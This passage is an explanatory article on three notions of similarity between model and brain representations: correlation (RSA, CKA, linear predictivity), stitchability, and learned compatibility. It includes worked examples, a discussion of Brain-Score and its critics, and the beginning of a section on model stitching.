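# Correlation, stitchability and learned compatibility: three notions of similarity between the representations of models and brains

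## What does it mean to say that a model and a brain represent things alike?

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compare activity inside artificial neural networks with activity in brains. An artificial neural network, or model, is a program that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output through a long series of simple calculations, whose numerical settings come from training on examples. When the two kinds of activity resemble each other, researchers often conclude that the model represents images or words as the brain does. This can mean that the activity of the two systems is correlated across the same stimuli, that one system's activity can replace the other's and still do its job, or that one system can quickly learn to use the other's representations. Two systems may pass one of these tests and fail another, so the meaning of a study's conclusion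 depends on which test it used.

### Layers, readouts and activation matrices

A model consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network with L layers as a chain of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. Cutting the chain after a chosen layer divides the model into two parts. The early part turns a stimulus into a pattern of activations, which is the model's representation of that stimulus at that layer. The later part, the readout, turns the pattern into an answer, such as the label "dog". Brains can't be divided this cleanly, but the same terms apply. A representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus evokes in a chosen region, and the readout is whatever downstream turns that activity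 into a decision.

xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the usual way to compare a model with a brain, which starts from a shared set of stimuli. Researchers run every stimulus through the model and record the activations in a matrix X, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. They then show the same stimuli to a person or an animal and record the responses in a second activation matrix, Y, with the stimuli in the same order and one column per neuron, sensor or small volume of brain tissue. The two activation matrices have the same number of rows but usually different numbers of columns, and the columns of X are not matched in advance to the columns of Y.

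*Universal dimensions of visual representation* uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans from eight people who looked at thousands of photographs. All eight saw the same 872 images at least once, so each person's responses to those images form a matrix with 872 rows, one per image. These rows line up with those of the other people and of any model given the same images. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) applies the same approach to text. It runs one set of language stimuli through small language models, records the activity after each of twelve blocks of layers, and compares it with brain recordings for the same stimuli. Each model therefore yields twelve activation matrices, so a claim that the model resembles the brain needs to specify which layer and which brain region.

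### What brain recordings catch and miss

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity in people without surgery. Each column of the data is a voxel, a small cube of tissue. Active neurons need more energy, which changes the flow and oxygen content of the blood around them, and the scanner detects that change a few seconds later, as the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. Each voxel pools the signal from many cells. According to *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*, a typical voxel is 3 mm on a side, whereas cells in the primate visual cortex that prefer the same edge orientation cluster in columns about half a millimetre across. The Natural Scenes Dataset uses smaller voxels of 1.8 mm, which are still more than three times as wide as an orientation column.

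Implanted electrodes record the responses of neurons directly, mostly in animals. Researchers can read every unit of a model but often only a small number of units in a brain (Kazemian, 2025, *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, a Stanford lecture). This makes negative findings hard to interpret. If no combination of the recorded neurons reproduces some feature of the model's activity, the brain may lack that feature, or the electrodes may have missed the neurons that carry it. Comparisons can also mix instruments. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known study of the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, which used electrodes in monkeys and a scanner for humans.

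Brain recordings are also noisy. A trained model ordinarily produces the same activations each time it receives the same photograph, but a person's measured responses vary because the head moves, the eyes wander and attention drifts. Researchers usually deal with this by showing images repeatedly. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, as *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* describes it, participants saw each image three times over 30 to 40 sessions, and analysts often average the three responses. Another dataset, which appears in *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, has 1,200 training images that each person saw once and 50 test images that each person saw 35 times. If the noise averages zero and is independent from one showing to the next, averaging three responses cuts its variance to a third, and averaging 35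 cuts it to a thirty-fifth.

Some noise always remains, and the noise ceiling estimates the limit this puts on any model's predictions. One common method splits the repeated measurements into two halves and correlates them, because a model can hardly be expected to predict the brain much better than one half of the data predicts the other. In Kazemian's example, a model that captures 20% of the variance in a recording would have captured four fifths of the predictable variance if the ceiling were 25%. The ceiling is designed for cases where a model predicts brain activity. When brain activity is the input, noise in the recording can cause a failure even if the brain's code would have worked.

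### Three claims about one pair of systems

Take a model that names the object in a photograph, and a person who looked at the same photographs in a scanner.

A claim of correlation is that the two activation matrices share statistical structure, and testing it changes neither system. Researchers might ask whether photographs that evoke similar patterns in the model also evoke similar patterns in the person's visual cortex. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests this by correlating the two systems' tables of dissimilarities between all pairs of stimuli, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike their tables of similarities are, from 0 to 1. A third measure, linear predictivity, fits a linear map from the model's units to the voxels and tests its predictions on photographs left out of the fit. None of these scores involves either system's readout, so they don't show whether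 the model or the brain uses the shared structure.

Stitchability is the degree to which one system, the receiver, still does its task when activity from another system, the donor, replaces its own partway through. With a person as donor and a model as receiver, researchers feed the person's voxel activity into the model's later layers and see whether those layers still name the object. A simple trained map, the stitching layer, first converts the voxel values into input that the later layers can accept. The later layers are frozen, meaning that their settings do not change. Stitchability is defined relative to a stated kind of stitching layer.

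Learned compatibility allows the receiver to change. The model would be given voxel patterns with the correct object names, and would adjust its parameters until it could name the objects in new photographs from voxel activity with, say, 80% accuracy. The less data or training this takes, the more compatible the representations are. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance is called its sample complexity. This number matters because a flexible enough receiver with unlimited examples could learn almost any code that contains the needed information, even one very different from its own.

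| Claim | Held fixed | Fitted | Scored | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, by RSA or CKA | Both systems | Nothing | Agreement between two tables of pairwise relations | None |
| Correlation, by linear predictivity | Both systems | A linear map between the matrices | Accuracy on held-out stimuli | From predictor to predicted |
| Stitchability | The donor and the receiver's readout | The stitching layer | The receiver's performance on its task | From donor to receiver |
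| Learned compatibility | The donor's representation | The receiver, in whole or in part | Data or training needed to reach a stated performance | From donor to receiver |

Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute, writing in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, warns against mixing similarity scores that have a direction with scores that don't. He says a high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score, from RSA or CKA, means that the two organise their information in the same way. One-way relations are fairly common. The xcorr essay gives the example of GPT-4, which has material on several languages and markup formats, while most people know only a few, so a brain might resemble the model more than the model resembles the brain.

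An even simpler case involves a single network. A layer computes its output from its input, so the layer itself is a map that lets the input stand in for the output. If the layer discards information, no map can fully recover the input from the output. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this case to argue that one successful stitch establishes only half of a similarity, and that the other half requires a stitch in the opposite direction. With a living brain, that other half is much harder to establish, because someone would have to write the model's activity into neurons.

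### The family of permitted maps

In the most literal kind of similarity, each unit of the model would match one neuron, but such a matching fails even between two people's brains. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that estimates of the number of neurons in the human neocortex differ between individuals by up to a factor of two, and that even the number of identifiable brain areas can vary. Almost every comparison therefore allows some mapping between the two systems, and any claim that they are alike depends partly on which mappings are allowed.

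The families of maps can be roughly ordered from strict to permissive. The strictest maps multiply an activation matrix by a permutation matrix, which only reorders its columns. Orthogonal maps multiply it by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which rotates or reflects the cloud of stimulus patterns and preserves every distance. Invertible linear maps can also stretch and shear the cloud, which changes distances, and nonlinear maps can bend it. Thobani and colleagues call one family stricter than another when it is a proper subset of the other, as permutations are of linear maps. Choosing a family means deciding which differences between two systems to ignore, and Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, stress that each measure ignores different ones. Measures that don't fit a map also ignore some differences.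 CKA, for example, gives the same score after any rotation, so it treats a rotated copy as the same representation.

Researchers disagree about which differences between representations to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and co-workers that invertible linear differences should not count, because a network's next linear layer could undo them without affecting the output. Kornblith and co-workers objected that training does not treat representations that differ in this way as equivalent, and that the rule fails when a matrix has more columns than rows. With N stimuli as rows and at least N columns, a matrix R whose rows are linearly independent can reproduce any target R′ exactly, because RW = R′ always has a solution W. A perfect linear fit is then no evidence that the two systems are alike. Researchers therefore score linear predictivity only on held-out stimuli,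 and usually penalise large weights in the fit.

Sucholutsky and colleagues give an example in which two similarity measures produce opposite results, though each is correct about what it measures. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another system does the reverse. The systems are identical under linear regression, since each signal can be recovered from either system. They are very different under RSA, since most of the activity represents A in the first system and B in the second.

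The idea of usable information puts the same point in exact terms. Let V be a family of permitted predictors, Z a representation and Y the thing to predict. Write H_V(Y | Z) for the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest it can reach when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

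Suppose two units are each on or off, with all four combinations equally common, and the picture shows a dog exactly when one is on and the other is off. Together the units determine whether there is a dog, so a predictor that can handle the combination extracts one full bit, while a linear predictor extracts nothing. Whether these units "represent" dogs therefore depends on V, the family of predictors allowed. Almudévar and Ortega apply the same idea to comparisons between systems: two representations can look distinct to a rigid family of predictors and identical to a more expressive one.

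To choose which maps to allow, Thobani and colleagues propose finding the strictest set that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then using that set between model and brain in both directions. A model would count as brain-like if it could pass for another member of the population. I find this the most principled answer available for correlation, but it doesn't settle what to allow for stitchability or learned compatibility. A stitching layer needs a limit because a powerful enough one could do much of the receiver's task on its own. In learned compatibility, changes to the receiver need a limit for the same reason.

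### Representational similarity, functional similarity and learning

The literature usually divides similarity measures into two kinds. Klabunde and colleagues define representational similarity as similarity between the activations of intermediate layers, and functional similarity as similarity between outputs. Correlation measures are representational. Stitching counts as functional, even though it works on intermediate activity, because its score is based on the combined system's output. *KLAS* (2026) describes functional similarity as interchangeability in downstream tasks, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes stitching as a test of "embedding compatibility". That term refers to whether one representation can be substituted for another, which is different from learned compatibility.

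Representational and functional similarity constrain each other only loosely. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the difference. But models with matching outputs can still have different representations. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer is fixed by the input. Their theorem, however, counts two representations as similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and it allows readouts good enough to extract that information. A high RSA or CKA score establishes neither condition.

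Learning fits poorly into either kind, since both compare systems as they stand. Of these frameworks, the one by Sucholutsky and colleagues comes closest to including it, by distinguishing between fitting a map on top of a frozen system and fine-tuning the system itself. They add that fine-tuning is informative about similarity only if it uses few training examples or limits how far the system's parameters can move, and if the result is tested on held-out measurements. This is close to learned compatibility, except that the fine-tuned system has to match the other system's representation rather than use it to do a task. Almudévar and Ortega also list linear probes, which are new linear readouts trained on a frozen representation, among the relatives of stitching. A probe's accuracy shows what a learner can eventually extract from a representation, but not how many examples it needs. Two representations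 may support the same final accuracy even if one requires ten examples and the other ten thousand.

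## What does a correlation between activations show?

Neuroscientists mostly use linear predictivity or RSA to compare models with brains, while CKA is the standard in machine-learning research. All three can give a high score to two systems that process images in very different ways. Researchers have also tested them on pairs of systems whose true relation they already knew, with mixed results.

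### Linear predictivity

Suppose researchers have one neuron's responses to 1,000 photographs and a model's activations for the same photographs. They set 100 photographs aside. On the other 900 they fit a weight for each of the model's units, so that the weighted sum of the units comes as close as possible to the neuron's response:

y = Xw + ε

Here y holds the neuron's responses, X is the model's activation matrix, w holds the weights, and ε is the difference between the responses and the weighted sum. The researchers then keep the weights fixed, predict the neuron's responses to the 100 photographs they set aside, and correlate the predictions with the measurements. The correlation coefficient r is 1 when predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers repeat this for other splits of the photographs and for every recorded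 neuron, and pool the results.

Finally, researchers divide the raw correlation by the noise ceiling, which they estimate by correlating two halves of the repeated measurements. Each half contains only half the data, so they first adjust that correlation upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.47, the reliability of the full recording is about 0.64. A perfect model could then reach a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.8 with the noisy measurements. Dividing a raw score of 0.6 by this ceiling gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

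### RSA and CKA on four photographs

RSA and CKA compare the two systems' tables without fitting a map. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes RSA with two functions that the researcher chooses. The inner function compares each pair of stimuli within one system, for example by the distance between their activity patterns, so N stimuli give N(N − 1)/2 values. The outer function, such as a correlation, then compares the two systems' lists of values.

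CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. In its linear form, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised, the similarity of two stimuli is the dot product of their activity patterns. If every column of X and Y has an average of zero, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two similarity tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

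An invented example shows how the scores behave. A model with two units and a brain region with two neurons respond to four photographs. Each number is a response relative to its column's average.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog facing right | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Car facing left | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Car facing right | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

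Both systems encode the kind of object in each photograph and the direction it faces, but the model responds mainly to the kind and the neurons mainly to the direction. Linear predictivity is perfect because neuron 1's response is always a third of unit 1's, and neuron 2's is always three times unit 2's. Weights fitted on any three photographs predict the fourth exactly.

XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 36, and YᵀX has 12 and 12. All other entries are zero. The CKA score is (12² + 12²)/(36² + 4²) = 288/1312, or about 0.22.

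RSA compares the distances between patterns, and here we use squared distances. In the model, photographs of the same kind of object are 4 apart, photographs that differ only in the kind of object are 36 apart, and photographs that differ in both respects are 40 apart. In the neurons, the first two distances are 36 and 4 instead, and the third is still 40. An ordinary correlation between the two lists of distances gives −0.32. Some researchers compare the lists with cosine similarity instead, which doesn't subtract the average distance first, and this gives 0.65. Across the measures so far, the same responses have scored 1, 0.65, 0.22 and −0.32.

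Williams (2025) proved in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that RSA with squared distances and cosine similarity becomes identical to linear CKA once RSA includes mean-centring, which makes every row and column of each table average zero. The squared distance between stimuli i and j is D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, where K is the table of dot products. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both. This leaves the centred K multiplied by −2, and that factor cancels in the final ratio. In the example, centring lowers the RSA score from 0.65 to 0.22.

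Williams tentatively favours centring because uncentred scores can be inflated. For three stimuli in a plane, CKA can be zero, but the uncentred score is always at least one third. The proof does not cover the many RSA studies that compare tables by rank correlation. RSA and CKA still tend to agree on real recordings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between them across brain regions, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region that responds to objects and lower ones to early visual cortex.

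### What each score treats as the same

In the example, an invertible linear map turns the model's activity into the neurons' activity, so a score that is unaffected by such maps can't distinguish the two systems.

| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, as total variance explained without a penalty on weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if applied to the predictor, but can change if applied to the system it predicts |
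| RSA with Euclidean distances | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

CCA finds weighted sums of each system's units that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. Small choices within a method can also change which transformations leave its score unchanged. For example, many RSA studies define the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation across units. Computing this correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, which a rotation can change, so the score is no longer invariant to rotations. Linear predictivity loses its invariance to rotations of the brain data if researchers score each neuron separately and report the median.

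Kornblith and colleagues defend CKA's narrower tolerance by appealing to how networks learn. The usual training method adjusts a network fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching one axis changes what the network learns, while rotating all the axes together doesn't, at least in the linear case. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions. CCA discards this information by giving every direction equal weight, whereas CKA weights each pair of directions by how much variance they account for in the two systems.

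This weighting can be misleading, because the variance along a direction can depend on how the network happens to be built. If a network has ten copies of one unit, that unit's signal counts ten times in the similarity table, even if a later layer averages the copies back into one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that scaling and duplication can change raw linear CKA. Two networks that are exactly aligned in the paper's weaker sense may not have a high raw CKA score, but their score is perfect after correcting for scaling and duplication.

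The best argument for using these geometric scores is that they are related to what linear readouts can extract from each system. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from the premise that whatever a linear readout can extract from a region is readily available to the next stage of processing. They imagine assigning an arbitrary target number to every stimulus and fitting the best linear readout of those targets from each system, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA equals the average agreement between the two systems' readouts over random targets, after normalisation. In the four-photograph example, the penalty makes the model's readout of "dog or car" nine times as strong as its readout of direction, while the neurons' readout of direction is nine times as strong as their readout of "dog or car".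 Without the penalty, both systems would give both answers perfectly. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defends RSA on the similar ground that, once the noise is equal in all directions, the full table of distances captures the information available to any linear readout.

This links geometry to what a later stage could read, a link critics sometimes don't acknowledge. But the random targets in the theorem are mostly arbitrary labellings of pictures that no animal or model has any reason to compute. Harvey and colleagues give a separate formula for agreement on a single chosen task, and that agreement can be much higher or lower than the average over random targets. They also cite Maheswaranathan and co-workers, who found that recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) with different architectures solved a task by similar dynamical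 algorithms but had different geometries. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a shared method.

### Brain-Score and what people concluded from it

The best-known use of linear predictivity on brains is Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks vision models by their resemblance to the primate visual system. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which used recordings from two macaque monkeys viewing 2,560 greyscale images. Each showed an object, such as a chair, a plane or a face, in a random position against an unrelated natural background. Electrodes recorded 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) and 88 in V4, an earlier visual area. The monkeys saw each image about 50 times in all, for a tenth of a second each time, and the analysis used the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

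The team compressed each model layer to 1,000 dimensions and then fitted a form of linear regression restricted to 25 components, because ordinary regression was slow and unstable with so many units. A region's score was the median correlation over its recording sites, averaged over splits of the images. The overall Brain-Score was the mean of the V4 score, the IT score and a behavioural score, which measured whether the same images were hard for the model as for people.

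The premise behind the ranking was that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. Schrimpf and colleagues called the top three networks of 2018 the most brain-like and described the best-scoring model as the current best understanding of how the brain works. *Brain-Like Object Recognition* later presented CORnet-S, a small network designed with Brain-Score as a guide, as the best model of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that ends in IT. Researchers have drawn similar conclusions from RSA. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study in which Cichy and co-workers took matching distance tables as evidence that the brain's visual hierarchy arises from the demands of categorising objects.

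Schrimpf and colleagues noted that no network captured all the predictable variation in the recordings. Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but this relation was weak among networks above 70% accuracy. Very different networks can also score well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) applied RSA to nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers. All nine predicted the human data well once the researchers had trained them and reweighted their features to fit the brain, so a good score did little to single out one design.

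Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, asked what part of an image produces a good Brain-Score. They used the fact that the monkeys had seen the same objects in the same pose on different backgrounds. After fitting the regression in the usual way, they tested it on 168 pairs of images. The network received either the image the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the same object from the same angle on another background (the swap condition). In the swap condition, the variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks they tested.

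On this dataset, a large share of the predictive success came from parts of the picture other than the object. Neurons in IT may respond to backgrounds too, in which case a model that predicts those responses has captured something real. Another monkey's IT might also predict less well if that monkey had seen a different background. One can reasonably defend the benchmark on these grounds, but only by giving up the claim that Brain-Score measures how closely a model resembles the brain in recognising objects.

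### Mimicry between systems that use different features

Dujmović and colleagues constructed systems that used different information but had similar distance tables. They call this a mimic effect. A modulation effect occurs when two fixed systems look similar on one set of stimuli and dissimilar on another.

In their simplest demonstration, two systems receive points on a plane. Similarity depends on the distance between two points in one system, and only on the angle between their directions from the origin in the other. When the points form one cluster around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and in different directions, and the two systems' tables of pairwise similarities correlate strongly. When the same systems receive clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are far apart but in the same direction, and the correlation is low.

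The team then trained one image-recognition network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on copies in which the position of a single pixel gave away the category. The networks trained on the copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and performing near chance when it was missing. In one condition, the team had searched for pixel positions whose distances from each other matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. In that condition, the RSA score between the two kinds of network on images with the pixel was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those distances, and low in every condition when the pixel was missing.

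The team also applied this method to recordings from macaque IT. They placed a patch of five by five pixels in images so that the distances between its positions matched the distances between eight categories in the monkeys' activity. Networks that had learned only to find the patch matched the RSA score of a network trained on ImageNet and then on the images shown to the monkeys. Despite this score, a patch detector is unlikely to represent chairs and faces as a monkey does.

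This result is limited in several ways. The monkeys never saw the patches, whereas an ordinary study shows both systems the same images. The team also chose the positions using the brain data they wanted to match. A further experiment, with recordings from human IT, partly addresses the second objection. The researchers placed the pixels by hand according to the natural hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another, faces near other faces, and so on. The networks again did as well as one trained on natural images, and random placement lowered the score significantly. Textures, colours and shapes in real photographs may follow the same hierarchy, since cats share more of these features with dogs than with aeroplanes. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether such confounds produced the published scores for natural images, and they say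 that their results are not a reason to reject RSA itself.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists would reject the premise of this criticism. On a holist view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, so two systems with the same table of distances represent the stimuli alike, whatever features they started from. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the modulation effect is a problem even for holists, because changing the stimuli can reverse the verdict. They also say that most neuroscientists want to know whether a visual system uses shape or surface reflectance, which the table doesn't reveal. A holist can accept both points and limit the claim to the stimuli in the study, which is as far as the evidence supports it.

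### Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test a similarity score on systems whose relationship they already know, the easiest case being pure noise. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that ordinary CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data. When units greatly outnumber stimuli, random response patterns are almost at right angles to one another, so each stimulus resembles only itself in both systems and the two similarity tables look alike. With 100 stimuli and 900 units of noise in each system, the formula gives about 0.9. With real neural data, shuffling which response belongs to which stimulus barely changed the uncorrected score. A debiased version of CKA removes the problem, and the paper found positive alignment driven by the stimuli only with that version. A high CKA computed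 from few stimuli and many units is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless the researchers used the correction.

CKA did much better in a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points, took each layer of one copy, and looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on how the researchers summarised it. With transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that the regressions were scored on the same data they were fitted to, so overfitting may explain some of the failures.

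Han and co-workers ran a fairer comparison in 2023, which scored regression on held-out data. A hidden network stood in for the brain, and the task was to identify its architecture from several candidates. When the true architecture was among the candidates, CKA identified every architecture and regression identified most of them. When it was absent, CKA was poor at telling whether the hidden network was a transformer or a convolutional network, an older design for images, and regression was somewhat better. The hidden network's activations contained no noise, so the test was easier than a study of a real brain.

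Avitan and Golan used human judgements instead of brain recordings, and added realistic noise. In the dataset they used, people had seen three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. For each of twenty candidate vision networks, they fitted a matrix W that transformed the network's activations so that the similarities between photographs predicted 4.5 million human choices. They then adjusted the randomness of each fitted network's choices until those choices were as variable as people's.

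Next, the researchers used one fitted network to generate artificial choices in place of the human participants' choices. They returned to the original activations of all twenty networks, including the one that had generated the data, and fitted a new W for each network to the artificial choices. They then compared how accurately the networks predicted choices about photographs held out from the fit. If predictive accuracy identifies the right representation, the network that generated the data should predict best. The researchers repeated this with each network as the source and 30 random samples of stimuli per network, giving 600 simulated studies at each dataset size.

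| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the true source won |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The errors followed a pattern, in that a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly scored highest on data that other networks had produced. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions didn't help, and with thirty candidates the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even identifying whether the source had learned from labels, from images alone or from images paired with text succeeded in only 73.7% of cases. Networks that W had reshaped most were especially hard to identify from their own data.

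Restricting W made the true source easier to find but made every network worse at predicting people, which Avitan and Golan describe as a trade-off between accuracy and identifiability. Their results bear most directly on studies that declare one network the most human-like because it came first by a small margin. Defenders of flexible fitting can rightly point out that brain recordings contain far more information per stimulus than a single choice among three pictures, and Avitan and Golan say the size of the problem for neural data is unknown. For methods without fitting, there is some evidence from real recordings. Schütt and co-workers report that they used RSA to tell brain areas apart in realistic samples of data from fMRI and from calcium imaging, which films neurons as they fire. But a real study never includes the true model among its candidates, so these tests are easier in that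 respect than the problem they simulate.

Other studies tested whether a score changes with the quantity a researcher cares about. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated two brain areas and varied how similarly they responded to the stimulus features that a model captured, and how much both responded to features it missed. Neither the accuracy of predictions from the model nor RSA changed, whether RSA compared the areas with the model or with each other. Two areas can be equally predictable from one model and still respond to different parts of what it represents.

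*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses RSA to compare many small networks, each trained to report two known features of its input. Networks trained on the same two features should have had the highest RSA scores, followed by networks with one feature in common. The scores did not reliably follow this order, because some features accounted for much more of the variance in the activations than others, even when a network had learned to report both.

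*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing two systems only along the dimensions that matter for a decision. In its simulation, RSA soon stopped rising because variation irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant part, while decision variable correlation responded only to the relevant part. On the monkey recordings, however, this weakness of RSA did not change the conclusion. The two measures were positively correlated, and RSA between categories reproduced the paper's main finding that models with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less.

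### Which scores track behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged the measures by another standard. If two networks behave differently, a useful score should show that their representations differ. They compared 19 vision models, some of them untrained, on 20 sets of images that ranged from silhouettes and stylised pictures to faces and flowers. They calculated eight representational scores for every pair of models. They also trained a linear readout on each model's activations and compared the models' answers, including which images they got wrong and which categories they confused. They then correlated each representational score with the average behavioural similarity across the pairs.

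| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance scales two sets of activity patterns to the same overall size, finds the rotation that best lines them up, and measures the remaining mismatch. Like RSA and CKA, it compares the overall geometry of the patterns. Linear predictivity was also poor at separating trained networks from untrained ones, with a gap of about half a standard deviation, compared with 3.7 for Procrustes distance. Bo and colleagues think linear predictivity is too flexible, since trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well.

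These results are a strong reason to prefer geometric scores for judging whether two vision models behave alike. They are weaker evidence about brains, because the study compared only models with one another. Its definition of behaviour may also favour the geometric scores, because every answer came from a linear readout of the same activations, and Harvey and colleagues' theorem already links CKA to agreement between linear readouts. Bo and colleagues accept that other readouts, such as one that depends on a few neurons, could change the ranking. They also averaged linear predictivity over both directions, which hides cases where one system predicts the other but not the reverse.

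Bo and colleagues recommend linear predictivity where prediction is the goal, as in brain–computer interfaces or in designing images to drive chosen neurons. In The Transmitter, Williams advises neuroscientists to report several measures and to stop ranking models on a single leaderboard. He also prefers measures that are true distances, under which two systems close to a third must be fairly close to each other, because these let researchers map many brains and models in one space. Bo and colleagues also argue that behaviour can't be the only standard. Large networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different internal means, and a measure that distinguishes them isn't wrong just because they behave the same way.

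## When can one model's activity stand in for another's?

Stitching tests something that correlation scores leave out, which is whether one network's readout can use another network's activity.

### How to stitch two networks

Take two trained networks that name the objects in photographs, one as the donor and the other as the receiver.

1. Cut both networks after a chosen layer. Keep the donor's early layers, f, and the receiver's late layers, h.
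2. Freeze f and h.
3. Put a small map s, the stitching layer, between them. The combined network answers a photograph x with h(s(f(x))).
4. Train s on labelled photographs. After each batch, an algorithm works backwards from the errors in the final answers to each weight in s, and adjusts the weights slightly.
5. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new photographs, and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

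Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty. If L is a network's error and S is the family of permitted maps,

penalty = min L(h ∘ s ∘ f) − L(receiver), with the minimum taken over all s in S.

If the receiver alone mislabels 6% of photographs and the stitched network mislabels 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means the receiver does better with the donor's activity than with its own. Training doesn't always find the best map in S, so a measured penalty can be larger than the true one.

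The stitching layer is normally linear, or linear with a constant added (an affine map). In a convolutional network, a layer's activity is a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position in the picture. The usual stitching layer for these networks is a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the values at each position with weighted sums of those values, using the same weights everywhere. A layer with 64 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions holds 3,136 numbers, so an unrestricted linear map between two such layers would need nearly ten million weights, while a 1×1 convolution needs only 4,096. For transformers, which divide a picture into patches, researchers apply the same linear map to every patch. Brain recordings have no such shared grid, so they need other kinds of map.

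Using a 1×1 convolution as the stitching layer makes the test sensitive to some differences that CKA ignores. Shuffling the positions in every feature map leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout that the later layers depend on, and the stitching layer can't restore it. Letting the stitching layer combine neighbouring positions seems to make little difference in practice. When Bansal and colleagues tried windows of up to 9 by 9, the error hardly changed.

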